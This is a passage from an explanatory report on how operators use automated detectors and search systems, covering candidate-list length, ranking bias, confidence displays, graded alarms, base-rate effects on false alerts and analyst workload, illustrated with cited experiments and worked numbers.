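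The software also makes the officer's task harder. In an older experiment that White and colleagues cite, people made errors on 30% of line-ups of ten faces, with photos taken minutes apart. Ageing explains part of the difference, but it can't explain the errors on lists without a match. White and colleagues attribute those errors to lookalikes, since software searching a million faces finds closer lookalikes than a researcher choosing from a small collection.

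### What a longer list adds

A longer list can only raise the containment rate, but sometimes it barely does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs continuing tests of face and fingerprint search. NIST's *IARPA N2N (Sequestered)* gives results for latent prints, the often partial and smudged marks that fingers leave on surfaces. These are the containment rates for an NEC algorithm:

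| Candidates on the list | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that contain the match | 36.62% | 37.15% | 38.25% | 38.91% | 40.23% | 40.67% |

The second candidate adds half a percentage point to the chance that the list contains the match, and the next 98 together add three and a half. Extending the list from ten prints to 100 therefore helps the examiner find more matches only if their success rate on lists that contain the match stays above 38.91 / 40.67 = 95.7% of their rate on lists of ten. An examiner who found 80% of the matches on lists of ten would need to find at least 76.5% on lists of 100.

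With good photos, looking past the first candidate gains even less. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), one leading algorithm searched 12 million people and failed to rank the match first in 0.14% of searches. It left the match out of the top 50 in 0.09%. Over 10,000 such searches, an operator who checked all 50 candidates instead of only the first would see 490,000 more faces and could find five more matches.

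People are also worse at searching long lists. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the length of face lists, first for inexperienced reviewers and then for experienced ones. In both groups, lists of 100 faces led to fewer correct picks and more false alarms. People also took longer and were less confident. They became worse at finding the match, rather than just more willing to choose someone, since greater willingness should have raised correct picks as well as false alarms.

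Longer lists produce some extra false alarms simply because each candidate is another chance to be wrong. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions*, a study of 156 fingerprint examiners who judged one candidate at a time, reports that they wrongly declared a match for 0.2% of non-matching pairs drawn from searches of an FBI database. If that rate applied independently to every print on a list, an examiner would make at least one false identification on 3% of 15-print lists that contain no match (1 − 0.998^15), and on 18% of such lists with 100 prints. The real increase is probably smaller, since prints further down a list tend to resemble the mark less.

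In Heyer and colleagues' experiment, reviewers tended to reach their correct answers quickly, and those who hadn't found a match went on to make error-prone guesses. It might therefore be better to let the operator answer "none of these" after a first pass than to encourage a longer search, although the experiment didn't test such a rule.

### Errors at the top of the list

White and colleagues shuffled their lists, but search software normally puts the highest score first. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether this order affects fingerprint examiners. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of 15 prints, an average of 160 lists each, as part of their normal casework. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers put first, last or close to one end.

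The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. Examiners more often made false identifications from the top of the list, even when the match was further down. Dror and Wertheim (2011) wrote in an earlier report on the research, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, that the similarity scores of the matching prints made no difference.

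Examiners have a reason to pay more attention to the top of the list, because in ordinary searches most matches come first. The experiment was designed to break that pattern. But the examiner is supposed to provide a second opinion, and if the software's ranking makes a print look like a better match, the same mistake can affect both opinions.

Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, warn that when 95% of matches are ranked first, examiners may start to skip the other candidates. They report that the Dutch national police are considering removing the candidates' scores and shuffling their order, but say this needs more research.

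Shuffling the list takes extra time, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose 1,000 searches each return a list of 15 prints that includes the match. The match is in first place in 950 of them and spread evenly over the other places in the remaining 50. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the match makes 950 + 50 × 8.5 = 1,375 comparisons. On shuffled lists the match is in eighth place on average, so the total is 8,000. But if another 9,000 searches have no match, the examiner has to compare all 15 prints in each, whatever their order. That adds 135,000 comparisons with or without shuffling, so shuffling increases the overall total by only about 5%.

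The FBI's fingerprint unit, by contrast, has come to rely more on the software. *Next Generation Identification system* describes internal tests in which the gap between the first and second candidates' scores was the best sign that the first was correct. Because the algorithm has improved, examiners now compare fewer candidates per search, which saves work but gives them fewer chances to catch the software's mistakes. The US Departments of Justice (DOJ) and Homeland Security advise police using face recognition to review the top candidates by hand before focusing on one, and to treat the result only as a lead.

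Shuffling can't prevent every wrong pick, either. White and colleagues' participants had no ranking to follow and still often chose the wrong person.

### The temptation to choose someone

People may assume that a list of suspects includes the culprit. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 members of the public compared a photo of a robber with three candidates and could answer "none of them". None of the candidates was the robber, but 74% of people picked one. In a second task with other faces, 57% did.

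The 74% is weaker evidence than it looks, because people clicking at random among the four possible answers would have picked a candidate 75% of the time. Most participants also failed an attention check. They weren't all clicking at random, since their other answers followed a pattern and the 57% is well below what random clicking would give. Still, we can't tell from this study how often a careful professional would make the same mistake.

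The first task also gave each candidate a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber's, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest. But they picked the three candidates about equally often. The second task replaced the scores with a randomly assigned piece of background about each man. People picked the man with a record of similar crimes 51% of the time, about twice as often as either of the others. The race of the faces also differed between the two tasks, so the experiment doesn't establish that a criminal record sways people more than a score does.

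Scores and labels can also change how much similarity people require before they call two faces a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, volunteers judged pairs of faces, sometimes with a label showing an earlier decision about the pair. The labels moved the volunteers' similarity ratings by a full step on the scale but didn't help them tell matching pairs from non-matching ones.

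Stewart and Kukucka discuss hiding the score until the operator has recorded an answer as one remedy. The system can then use both the answer and the score, without the score influencing what the operator sees in the faces. In UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, White describes a test on pairs of faces in which combining one examiner's responses with the leading algorithm's gave perfect accuracy, better than either alone. Nobody has shown that this works as well for lists of lookalikes.

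### A fixed list or a threshold

Another way to avoid wrong picks is to show an empty list when nothing is similar enough. NIST tests search software with and without a score threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) illustrates both modes with one search, whose eight best scores start at 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626 and fall to 0.016. In "investigation" mode there is no threshold, and the operator reviews up to eight candidates. In "identification" mode the operator reviews only candidates that score above a threshold, here 3.0, so the second candidate is narrowly excluded.

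With a fixed-length list, every search for someone who isn't in the database returns false candidates. NIST's 2019 report therefore gives this mode a false positive rate of 100% and assumes that a person will always review the results. A threshold makes human review rare, but it hides some correct matches with low scores.

*FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary of March 2023 NIST results by the developer Neurotechnology, gives the share of existing matches that the software failed to return when it showed only the top candidate and when it showed candidates above a threshold. The threshold allowed a false candidate in 0.3% of searches for people who weren't in the database.

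| Search | Best algorithm, top candidate | Best algorithm, threshold | Neurotechnology, top candidate | Neurotechnology, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police photos, 12 million images | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Border photos at least ten years apart | 0.45% | 1.23% | 1.22% | 6.82% |
| Side views against frontal photos | 5.17% | 5.89% | 5.81% | 16.00% |
| Photos from immigration kiosks | 3.87% | 4.77% | 5.10% | 24.12% |

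On good police photos, the best algorithms find almost as many matches with a threshold as without one. On kiosk photos, where people often look down at a touchscreen, Neurotechnology's algorithm ranked the right person first but below the threshold in at least 19% of searches (24.12% − 5.10%). A designer who compared the two algorithms only on their top candidates would see a gap of about one percentage point and miss the 19-point gap that appears with the threshold.

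The threshold saves the operator a lot of work when matches are rare. Suppose 25 of 10,000 kiosk searches have a match in the database. If the system returns a fixed-length list for every search, the operator has 10,000 lists to review. With Neurotechnology's threshold, the operator reviews about 30 false results and 19 real matches, and the system withholds or fails to find the other six matches.

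Search has kept improving. Grother's June 2026 talk describes ten algorithms searching for his 2004 portrait among photos of 12 million other people. They ranked it first, with a high score, even when the search photo showed him in shadow or turned 90 degrees from the camera. They did worse with the hardest photos. The portrait fell outside the top 50, or only one algorithm found it, in 15th place, or it came first with a weak score. A short list would miss the portrait in 15th place, and a strict threshold could exclude the weak match in first place.

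Thresholded search works almost perfectly on clean fingerprints. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports that software from the company Tech5 searched 1.6 million images of index fingers and missed 0.1% of matches, with false positives in at most 0.1% of searches. Without a threshold, it failed to rank the match first in 0.04% of searches. The latent-print algorithm above failed to rank the match first in 63%, so fixed lists and human examiners are still useful for marks from crime scenes.

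### From a list of faces to two labels

An operator can read "failed sensor; spoofing attack" in a second or two, so a two-label alert doesn't require the long, tiring searches that Heyer and colleagues studied. Checking the two causes may still take far longer than comparing two faces. The second label can also be much more useful than a second fingerprint. It raised the containment rate by almost 14 points on the water tank, while a second fingerprint raised it by half a point for the latent prints.

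The operator may also have better evidence. A passport officer looks at the same photos as the software, whereas an operator at the tank can inspect the sensor. The 48% accuracy on passport photos is therefore a poor predictor of how well an operator would choose between two causes. The two situations are much more alike, though, if the screen shows only the ambiguous readings.

Order could still matter with two labels, although no experiment here tested lists that short. An operator who checks the first cause, finds a slightly loose wire and stops looking would make much the same mistake as an examiner who settles on the print at the top. Shuffling the labels would probably be a bad remedy, because the first label is usually right, as it was on the tank, and the operator would no longer know which label had been ranked first. It might be better to keep the order and ask the operator to record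 one piece of evidence against each label before choosing.

The temptation to choose something may be a bigger problem for alerts, since an operator given two named causes has little reason to suspect a third. In the tank test, neither label was right in about 4% of cases. A "none of these" button is easy to add, but the face experiments suggest that people may not always use it when they should. To find out whether operators do, a designer would have to include training alerts where both labels are wrong, and count the wrong picks separately from the misses.

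## Telling the operator how sure the system is

When a confidence gate withholds a label, the designer still has to decide what to show the operator. Suppose the tank detector's best guess is a spoofing attack, but its probability is too low to pass the gate. The screen could show the readings alone, or add a notice that the system is unsure, the tentative label, or both. In an experiment that compared all four messages, the tentative label made people less accurate.

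### Four messages for the same photo

Bondi and colleagues used photos from camera traps in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often set off these cameras, so about seven in ten photos contain no animal, and the animals in the rest may be tiny and far away. A group of models scores each photo, and a gate defers a photo to people if its score falls in the range where people do better than the models. The researchers set the gate to defer about 1% of photos, which would cut the human work from roughly 300 hours a month to three. On test data, the models correctly classified 97.8% of the photos they kept and 57.7% of the 1,297 that the gate deferred.

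The experiment used only deferred photos. Each of 198 people judged 80 of them, 20 with each message, without knowing that the system had deferred them all.

| Message | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (photo only) | 58.4% |
| Notice of deferral | "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| Tentative label | "AI model predicts no animal present" | about 56.5% |
| Both | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" | about 59% |

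(The last two accuracies follow from the paper's averages for pairs of messages.) Overall, the notice raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and the label lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both differences were statistically significant. Guessing would score 50%, so these photos were hard.

Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people expect a difficult photo and concentrate harder. This is a guess, because they didn't record how long people took, but it fits one of their results. People were at about chance on photos that the models got wrong, with or without the notice, so it must have helped mainly on photos that the models got right, where there was probably more for a careful viewer to find.

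In the experiment, the notice appeared on only half of the photos, so it stood out. In a real system of this kind, every photo that reaches a person has been deferred, so the notice would appear on every screen and might soon stop having any effect.

### Why wrong labels did more harm than right labels did good

When the models mislabeled a photo, people who saw only the label were right 41.9% of the time, worse than a coin flip. With the other messages, they averaged 50.6%. Compared with no message, the label alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on these photos and raised it by only 5.1 points on the photos the models labeled correctly.

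Wrong labels could have changed more judgments than right ones without being more convincing, because people disagreed with them more often to begin with. When people saw no message, they agreed with the models' hidden label 69.6% of the time where it was right and 44.9% of the time where it was wrong. So out of 100 judgments of each kind, a right label could correct about 30 and a wrong label could spoil about 55. If one in six of the people who would otherwise have disagreed change their answer to match the label, 5 judgments are corrected and 9 are spoiled, which is almost exactly what happened.

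The wrong labels could sway more people because the photos that the models misclassified were also hard for people, who had little reason to resist a suggestion. Seeing the label increased agreement with it by 11.6 points when people were unsure of their own answer and by 4.5 points when they were confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that each extra point of confidence in one's own answer cut the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42%.

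The size of the harm also depends on how often the tentative label is right. The researchers chose the 80 photos so that the models were right about exactly half of them. If *q* is the share of right labels, and the two effects stay the same size, showing the label changes accuracy by

5.1 × *q* − 8.7 × (1 − *q*) points

The label's net effect is zero when *q* is 8.7 / 13.8 = 63%. At 50% the label causes a loss of 1.8 points, and at 57.7%, the rate for all deferred photos, it causes a loss of 0.7. The harm in real use would therefore probably be smaller than in the experiment, and a gate that also deferred easier cases might make the label useful. On the water tank, the first label was right in 53% to 64% of split votes, which is close to break-even. But the tank has 15 possible answers instead of two, so the 63% figure may not apply there.

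Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photos took the same test, and both did better with the notice, although combining the messages had a slightly different effect on them than on the other participants.

### Alarms with more than one level

A notice of deferral divides cases into sure and unsure. A likelihood alarm similarly divides alerts, using a second threshold to separate probable events from merely possible ones.

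Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a display of four numbers contained a signal, and a simulated monitor showed them how likely a signal was. The graded alarms could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. Only four people took part, so this was more of a pilot study.

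Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, describe a larger experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey and then extend it. Participants in a simulated chemical plant calculated orders while deciding whether to repair containers that an automatic check had flagged. Of every 100 containers, the check flagged 68, and 43% of those alerts were true. One group saw the same alarm for all 68. The other saw 16 alarms, of which 88% were true, and 52 warnings, of which 29% were true. The group with a single alarm acted on 70% of alerts. The group with two levels acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings, and completed more orders.

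The extension kept the 16 alarms and added a third kind of alert by dividing the 52 warnings into 18 that were true half the time and 34 that were true 18% of the time. The 44 students had no other information about the containers, so the number of alerts they acted on determines how many mistakes to expect. The table shows the expected mistakes for 100 containers. Its last column gives the fewest that anyone could expect from following a fixed rule for each kind of alert.

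| Kinds of alert | Alerts acted on | Needless repairs | Flagged faults left alone | Total mistakes | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 of 68 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 34.6 | 29 |
| Two | 28 of 68 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 22.1 | 17 |
| Three | 29 of 68 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.6 | 17 |

People with only one kind of alert would have done better by ignoring every alert. The third kind didn't lower the best possible total, because acting on an alert that is true half the time is, on average, no better or worse than ignoring it. But it did bring people much closer to that total. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that people simplified the display by acting on the two kinds of alert that were more likely to be true and ignoring the third. If so, a single alarm with a better threshold might work just as well.

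Graded alerts significantly reduced needless repairs but did not significantly reduce missed faults. The students in the experiment lost two points for either mistake, whereas in a real plant a missed fault is usually much worse. Of the 52 warnings in the two-level system, 15 were true and 37 were false, so acting on all of them is worthwhile if a missed fault is more than about 2.5 times (37/15) as bad as a needless repair. The students acted on only 12. If operators learn to ignore warnings, a graded alarm could make a dangerous plant less safe.

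Giving people a way to check alerts makes this less of a problem. In part of Wiczorek and Manzey's earlier experiment, participants could open the raw data before deciding. Participants with a single type of alert checked 92% of alerts, while those with two levels checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms. Both groups made equally few mistakes, but the group with two levels got more of its other work done. Checking was quick and always showed whether the alert was correct, which is rarely true of a suspected network attack.

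In four experiments with cockpit traffic alerts, Colcombe found that a lower alert threshold hurt performance on pilots' other tasks, and that grading the alerts by likelihood didn't make up for this.

### Confidence that changes with each case

Graded alarms put cases into a few bins, but a display can also show a confidence value that changes with each case or from moment to moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots and an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse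 their first response when that response didn't work.

This is probably the most encouraging result for detailed confidence displays, but the conditions were favourable. The pilots were experts, and the aircraft's handling gave them evidence independent of the aid.

In an earlier icing study by Sarter and others, accurate advice helped pilots, but inaccurate advice left them worse off than no aid. Inaccurate advice did more harm on command displays, which tell the pilot what to do, than on status displays, which describe the problem. For an uncertain event at the tank, "possible spoofing" is therefore likely to be a safer message than "isolate the network".

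*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a less useful result. The researchers asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 trials, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Some saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people, and these figures were well calibrated.

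People who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. Yet seeing it didn't make people's final answers more accurate. People were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Seeing a low number led people to rely on themselves in cases where they were also struggling.

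Displaying a probability helps the operator choose between the label and their own judgment only if their judgment is sometimes better. If the operator gets only half of the hard cases right, then with two classes and calibrated probabilities they never have a reason to overrule the label, because the more probable class always has a probability of at least 0.50. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from the model, but this barely lowered the model's accuracy and didn't change the outcome.

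Showing people a confidence score doesn't always change what they do. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI partners. Whether they switched answers depended a good deal on the quality of the explanation, and displayed confidence wasn't a strong predictor.

### How people read a language model's confidence

Many recent experiments use language models, which answer in prose. Readers judge the model's confidence from its wording, and they aren't good at it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which people didn't see, were higher for the right answer 75%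 to 78% of the time.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's confidence also rose substantially as the opening words changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". When the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence came closer to the model's real accuracy. This is decent evidence for reporting certainty in three plain categories, but nobody used a system that matched phrases to probabilities. The researchers simulated one by keeping only the judgments where the phrase happened to fit. The models they used, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are several generations old, but the effects of length and wording come from the readers and may well persist with newer models.

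*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A gate withholds mainly hard cases, so the confidence scores shown with deferred cases are the most likely to be too high.

Even an accurate confidence score can confuse people. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence displays. Some took a percentage to be the chance the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

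Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, some with a label, a percentage or a phrase indicating high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on a five-point scale, and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. In the percentage version, "low" was 30%, which taken literally means that the answer is probably wrong, yet the difference in ratings was no larger in that version. The differences between types of display were small, and in ratings of trust they disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Judging a single screenshot is very different from working with a system every day, but a designer shouldn't assume that a new operator will read "30%" as a warning.

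#### More detail, less checking

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no information about uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word.

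None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but also made them search the web less and open linked sources less often (for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty). The researchers suggest that this display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. That would be worrying at a plant, because the scores come from the same model as the answer and can share its mistakes.

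Explaining the uncertainty may not help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty rated their confidence at 5.78 out of 7, the same as those who got none. Reported reliance on the AI didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

### Learning what the numbers mean

People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated confidence number if they find out often enough whether the system was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether a simulated AI was right, based only on its stated confidence, and saw the correct answer after each of 50 trials. The AI's confidence followed one of four patterns, but its accuracy was 50% in all of them.

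| The AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Overconfidence did no lasting harm, because people learned to treat a score of 70% as a bad sign. The reversed scale was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw it never did. This suggests that for a trained operator, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values, as it does for a gate whose threshold comes from held-out errors.

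Operators rarely get such good feedback. They may learn the cause of an alert days later, or never, and they won't see 50 examples of a rare attack. An update to the model could also change what 70% means after they have got used to it. Without feedback, people may become confident just because the system reports high confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. Real-time feedback reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

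### Numbers, categories or no label

The best argument for numbers is that the right action depends on consequences the system may have no data on. Suppose checking for an intruder takes one hour, and ignoring a real attack leads to four hours of repairs by day but twenty at night, when nobody else would notice it. Checking saves time on average if the probability of an attack is above 1/4 by day or 1/20 at night. At a probability of 0.15, the night operator should check and the day operator needn't. If the display labels every probability below 0.30 "low", the night operator can't tell 0.02 from 0.15, and so can't tell whether to check.

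That argument depends on the numbers being calibrated and on operators having the time and training to use them. The pilots came closest to meeting those conditions, and they benefited. The evidence for showing numbers is much weaker where people and the model find the same cases hard, as in the income task, or where users see the numbers only occasionally and have to guess what they mean.

Categories suit operators who have other work to do and must quickly decide whether to respond. The chemical-plant experiments support this use, mainly because categories helped participants avoid needless work. Their weakness is that the thresholds reflect the designer's judgment of how serious each kind of error is, which may differ from the operator's. One remedy is to print the measured rate of true warnings beside each category, for example "warnings like this are true 29% of the time". The students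 in the second plant experiment learned these rates before the main task, so their results reflect the use of both categories and numbers.

Leaving out the tentative label has support in a narrower case, when the label is right less than about two thirds of the time and the operator has only the evidence that the model has already failed on. Bondi and colleagues' result is a reason to hide the label in that case but not the uncertainty, because telling the operator that the model had deferred helped. If the operator has independent evidence, a weak label can be worth showing because it suggests where to look first.

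For the tank, a sensible design to test would sound the alarm, show that the cause is uncertain, and hide the candidate causes and their probabilities until the operator has recorded a first opinion. A list of varying length would also show how uncertain the system is, but it would name the candidates immediately. Waiting for the operator's opinion would add a few seconds, which is acceptable for a doubtful level reading but perhaps not for an aircraft about to stall.

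## False alarms, workload and lost trust

How much an alert should show also depends on how many other alerts are waiting. An operator with three alerts to check in a morning can look into two possible causes for each, but one with a thousand may barely read each alert. When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce far more false alerts than true ones, and the false ones take up the operator's time and reduce their trust in the alerts.

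### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alerts

Suppose a network produces 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector raises an alert for 99% of the attacks and for 1% of the harmless events. That gives

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts

99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9 false alerts

So about 10 of 1,010 alerts are true. This share, here 1%, is the alert precision. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If π is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

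alert precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

The figure is low because an attack was very unlikely before the alert, with odds of 1 to 9,999. The alert is strong evidence and multiplies those odds by *d*/*f* = 99, but this only raises them to 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the best-known account of this problem in intrusion detection. It starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then describes a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about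 2% of its alarms would be true.

The detection rate matters much less, as the 100,000-event example also shows:

| Attacks detected | Harmless events that raise an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9.0% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 10 | 49.7% |
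| 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 10 | 41.2% |

Test results can hide these problems if the test set contains too many attacks or faults. On the water tank, only about 13% of the test cases were normal running, so 97% of the detector's alerts were true. Suppose the detector ran on a plant where one reading in a thousand is disturbed, and still raised an alert for 96% of disturbed readings and 20% of normal ones. In 100,000 readings it would raise about 96 true alerts and 19,980 false ones, so only about 0.5% of its alerts would be true.

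The probabilities on the screen can also be wrong when attacks are rare. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events gives an event a 0.90 probability of being an attack (odds of 9 to 1). On a network where one event in 10,000 is an attack, the correct odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of less than 0.1%. A confidence gate at 0.75 would still show the label. Recalibrating the model on cases with the real proportion of attacks would fix this, but a designer may need years of records to collect enough attacks.

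An operator can get better odds by waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. In the example, a second, independent alert about the same user would multiply the odds by 99 again and raise the probability of an attack to about 50%. But two alerts are often not independent, because the same harmless program can set off both.

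### From alerts to hours of work

The daily workload is the number of alerts multiplied by the time each one takes, and a team can keep up only if its staff have that much time. At five minutes each, 1,010 alerts a day take 5,050 minutes, or about 84 hours. If an analyst can spend six hours of a shift on alerts, the job needs about 14 analysts.

With ten analysts, the team gets through 720 alerts a day and leaves 290 unread. If they work in order of arrival, the backlog after five days is 1,450 alerts, so a new alert waits two days. After a month, the wait is twelve days. An intruder who needs only an afternoon will have finished long before an analyst reads the alert, even though the detector raised it at once.

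The team could instead drop the 290 alerts it can't reach. If it drops them at random, it reviews 71% of the true alerts and finds 7.1 attacks a day. A detector with a stricter threshold might catch only 90% of attacks but raise an alert for only 0.5% of harmless events. It would produce 9 true alerts and 500 false ones a day. The team could review them all, so it would find 9 attacks a day instead of 7.1, even though this detector has a lower detection rate. Both totals assume that analysts judge every alert they review correctly.

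That assumption is generous if operators hurry through the backlog. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an operator whose chance of a right decision rises with the time spent on an alert. The model is meant for attacks that flood operators with decoys, but ordinary false alarms create the same trade-off between checking more alerts and checking each one properly. In the paper's numerical results, the risk was lowest when the operator deliberately left some alerts unchecked. How quickly accuracy rises with time is an assumption of the model, so a real team can't use these results to decide how many alerts to skip.

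Delays also build up before a team reaches full capacity, because alerts come in bursts. For one analyst, with alerts arriving at random and review times that vary widely (exponentially, in the standard model), the average wait before a review starts is

*s* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where *s* is the average number of minutes per alert and ρ is the load, the share of the analyst's time that alerts take up. At five minutes per alert, the wait is 5 minutes at 50% load, 20 minutes at 80%, 45 minutes at 90% and 95 minutes at 95%.

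### What a second label and a gate do to the queue

A second label adds work to each alert because the operator has another cause to rule out. A gate on alarms changes the number of alerts. The table applies the formula to an analyst who receives 9.6 alerts an hour, and assumes that checking a second label takes one extra minute.

| Policy | Alerts per hour | Minutes per alert | Load | Average wait |
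|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 9.6 | 5 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| Always two labels | 9.6 | 6 | 96% | 144 minutes |
| Second label on 38% of alerts | 9.6 | 5.4 | 86% | 34 minutes |
| One label, stricter gate on alarms | 6 | 5 | 50% | 5 minutes |

One extra minute makes the wait seven times as long, because the analyst was already busy. The 38% in the third row is the share of split votes on the tank. In the last row, the gate removes 3.6 alerts an hour, and any real attacks among them go unseen.

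If a gate withholds only the name of the cause, the queue stays the same length, and the operator may take longer to find the cause without a suggested name to start from.

When most alerts are false, a second label probably takes more time than it saves. Showing it on all 1,010 alerts adds 1,010 minutes of work a day, but it can identify the right attack only in the ten real ones. On the tank, the second label corrected the first in about 14% of cases. At that rate it would correct 1.4 alerts a day, and each correction would have to save about 12 hours to make up for the added time. But if the second label can be "normal operation", an operator who reads "spoofing; normal operation" can see that the alert may well be false. If this saves a minute or two on most false alerts, the label is worth showing.

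### Ignoring alarms and distrusting silence

Operators can lose trust in a detector's alarms or in its silence. Meyer distinguished two responses to a detector, compliance and reliance, in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001) and developed the distinction in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting as though something is wrong when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

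The 2013 theft of credit card data from the US retailer Target may be an example of lost compliance. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that a new detection tool raised an alarm about the intruders' software. Security staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to their colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Scepticism about the tool might explain their inaction.

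A missing alert can be just as misleading as a false one. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes a fatal shooting at a Nashville school where a gun-detection system from Omnilert was running but gave no alert before the gunfire. Omnilert says the gunman wasn't close enough to the cameras. Staff who know this can no longer treat the absence of an alert as good evidence that nobody nearby has a gun.

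Operators rarely learn from experience how far to trust a detector's silence. In the 100,000-event example, only about one silent event in a million is an attack. But even without a detector, an operator who assumed that every event was harmless would be right 99.99% of the time. If the detector missed half of the attacks, the operator would still see about 99,000 silent events a day, of which only five would be attacks, and those might not be discovered for months. False alarms, by contrast, are obvious within minutes, which may be why operators complain more about them than about misses.

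The two kinds of trust, compliance and reliance, are not fully independent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an imperfect alarm. An alarm that tended to miss problems seemed to reduce only reliance. One that gave too many false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more. A plausible reason is that people stop trusting an alarm altogether when they catch it making obvious mistakes.

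#### Is 70% reliability enough?

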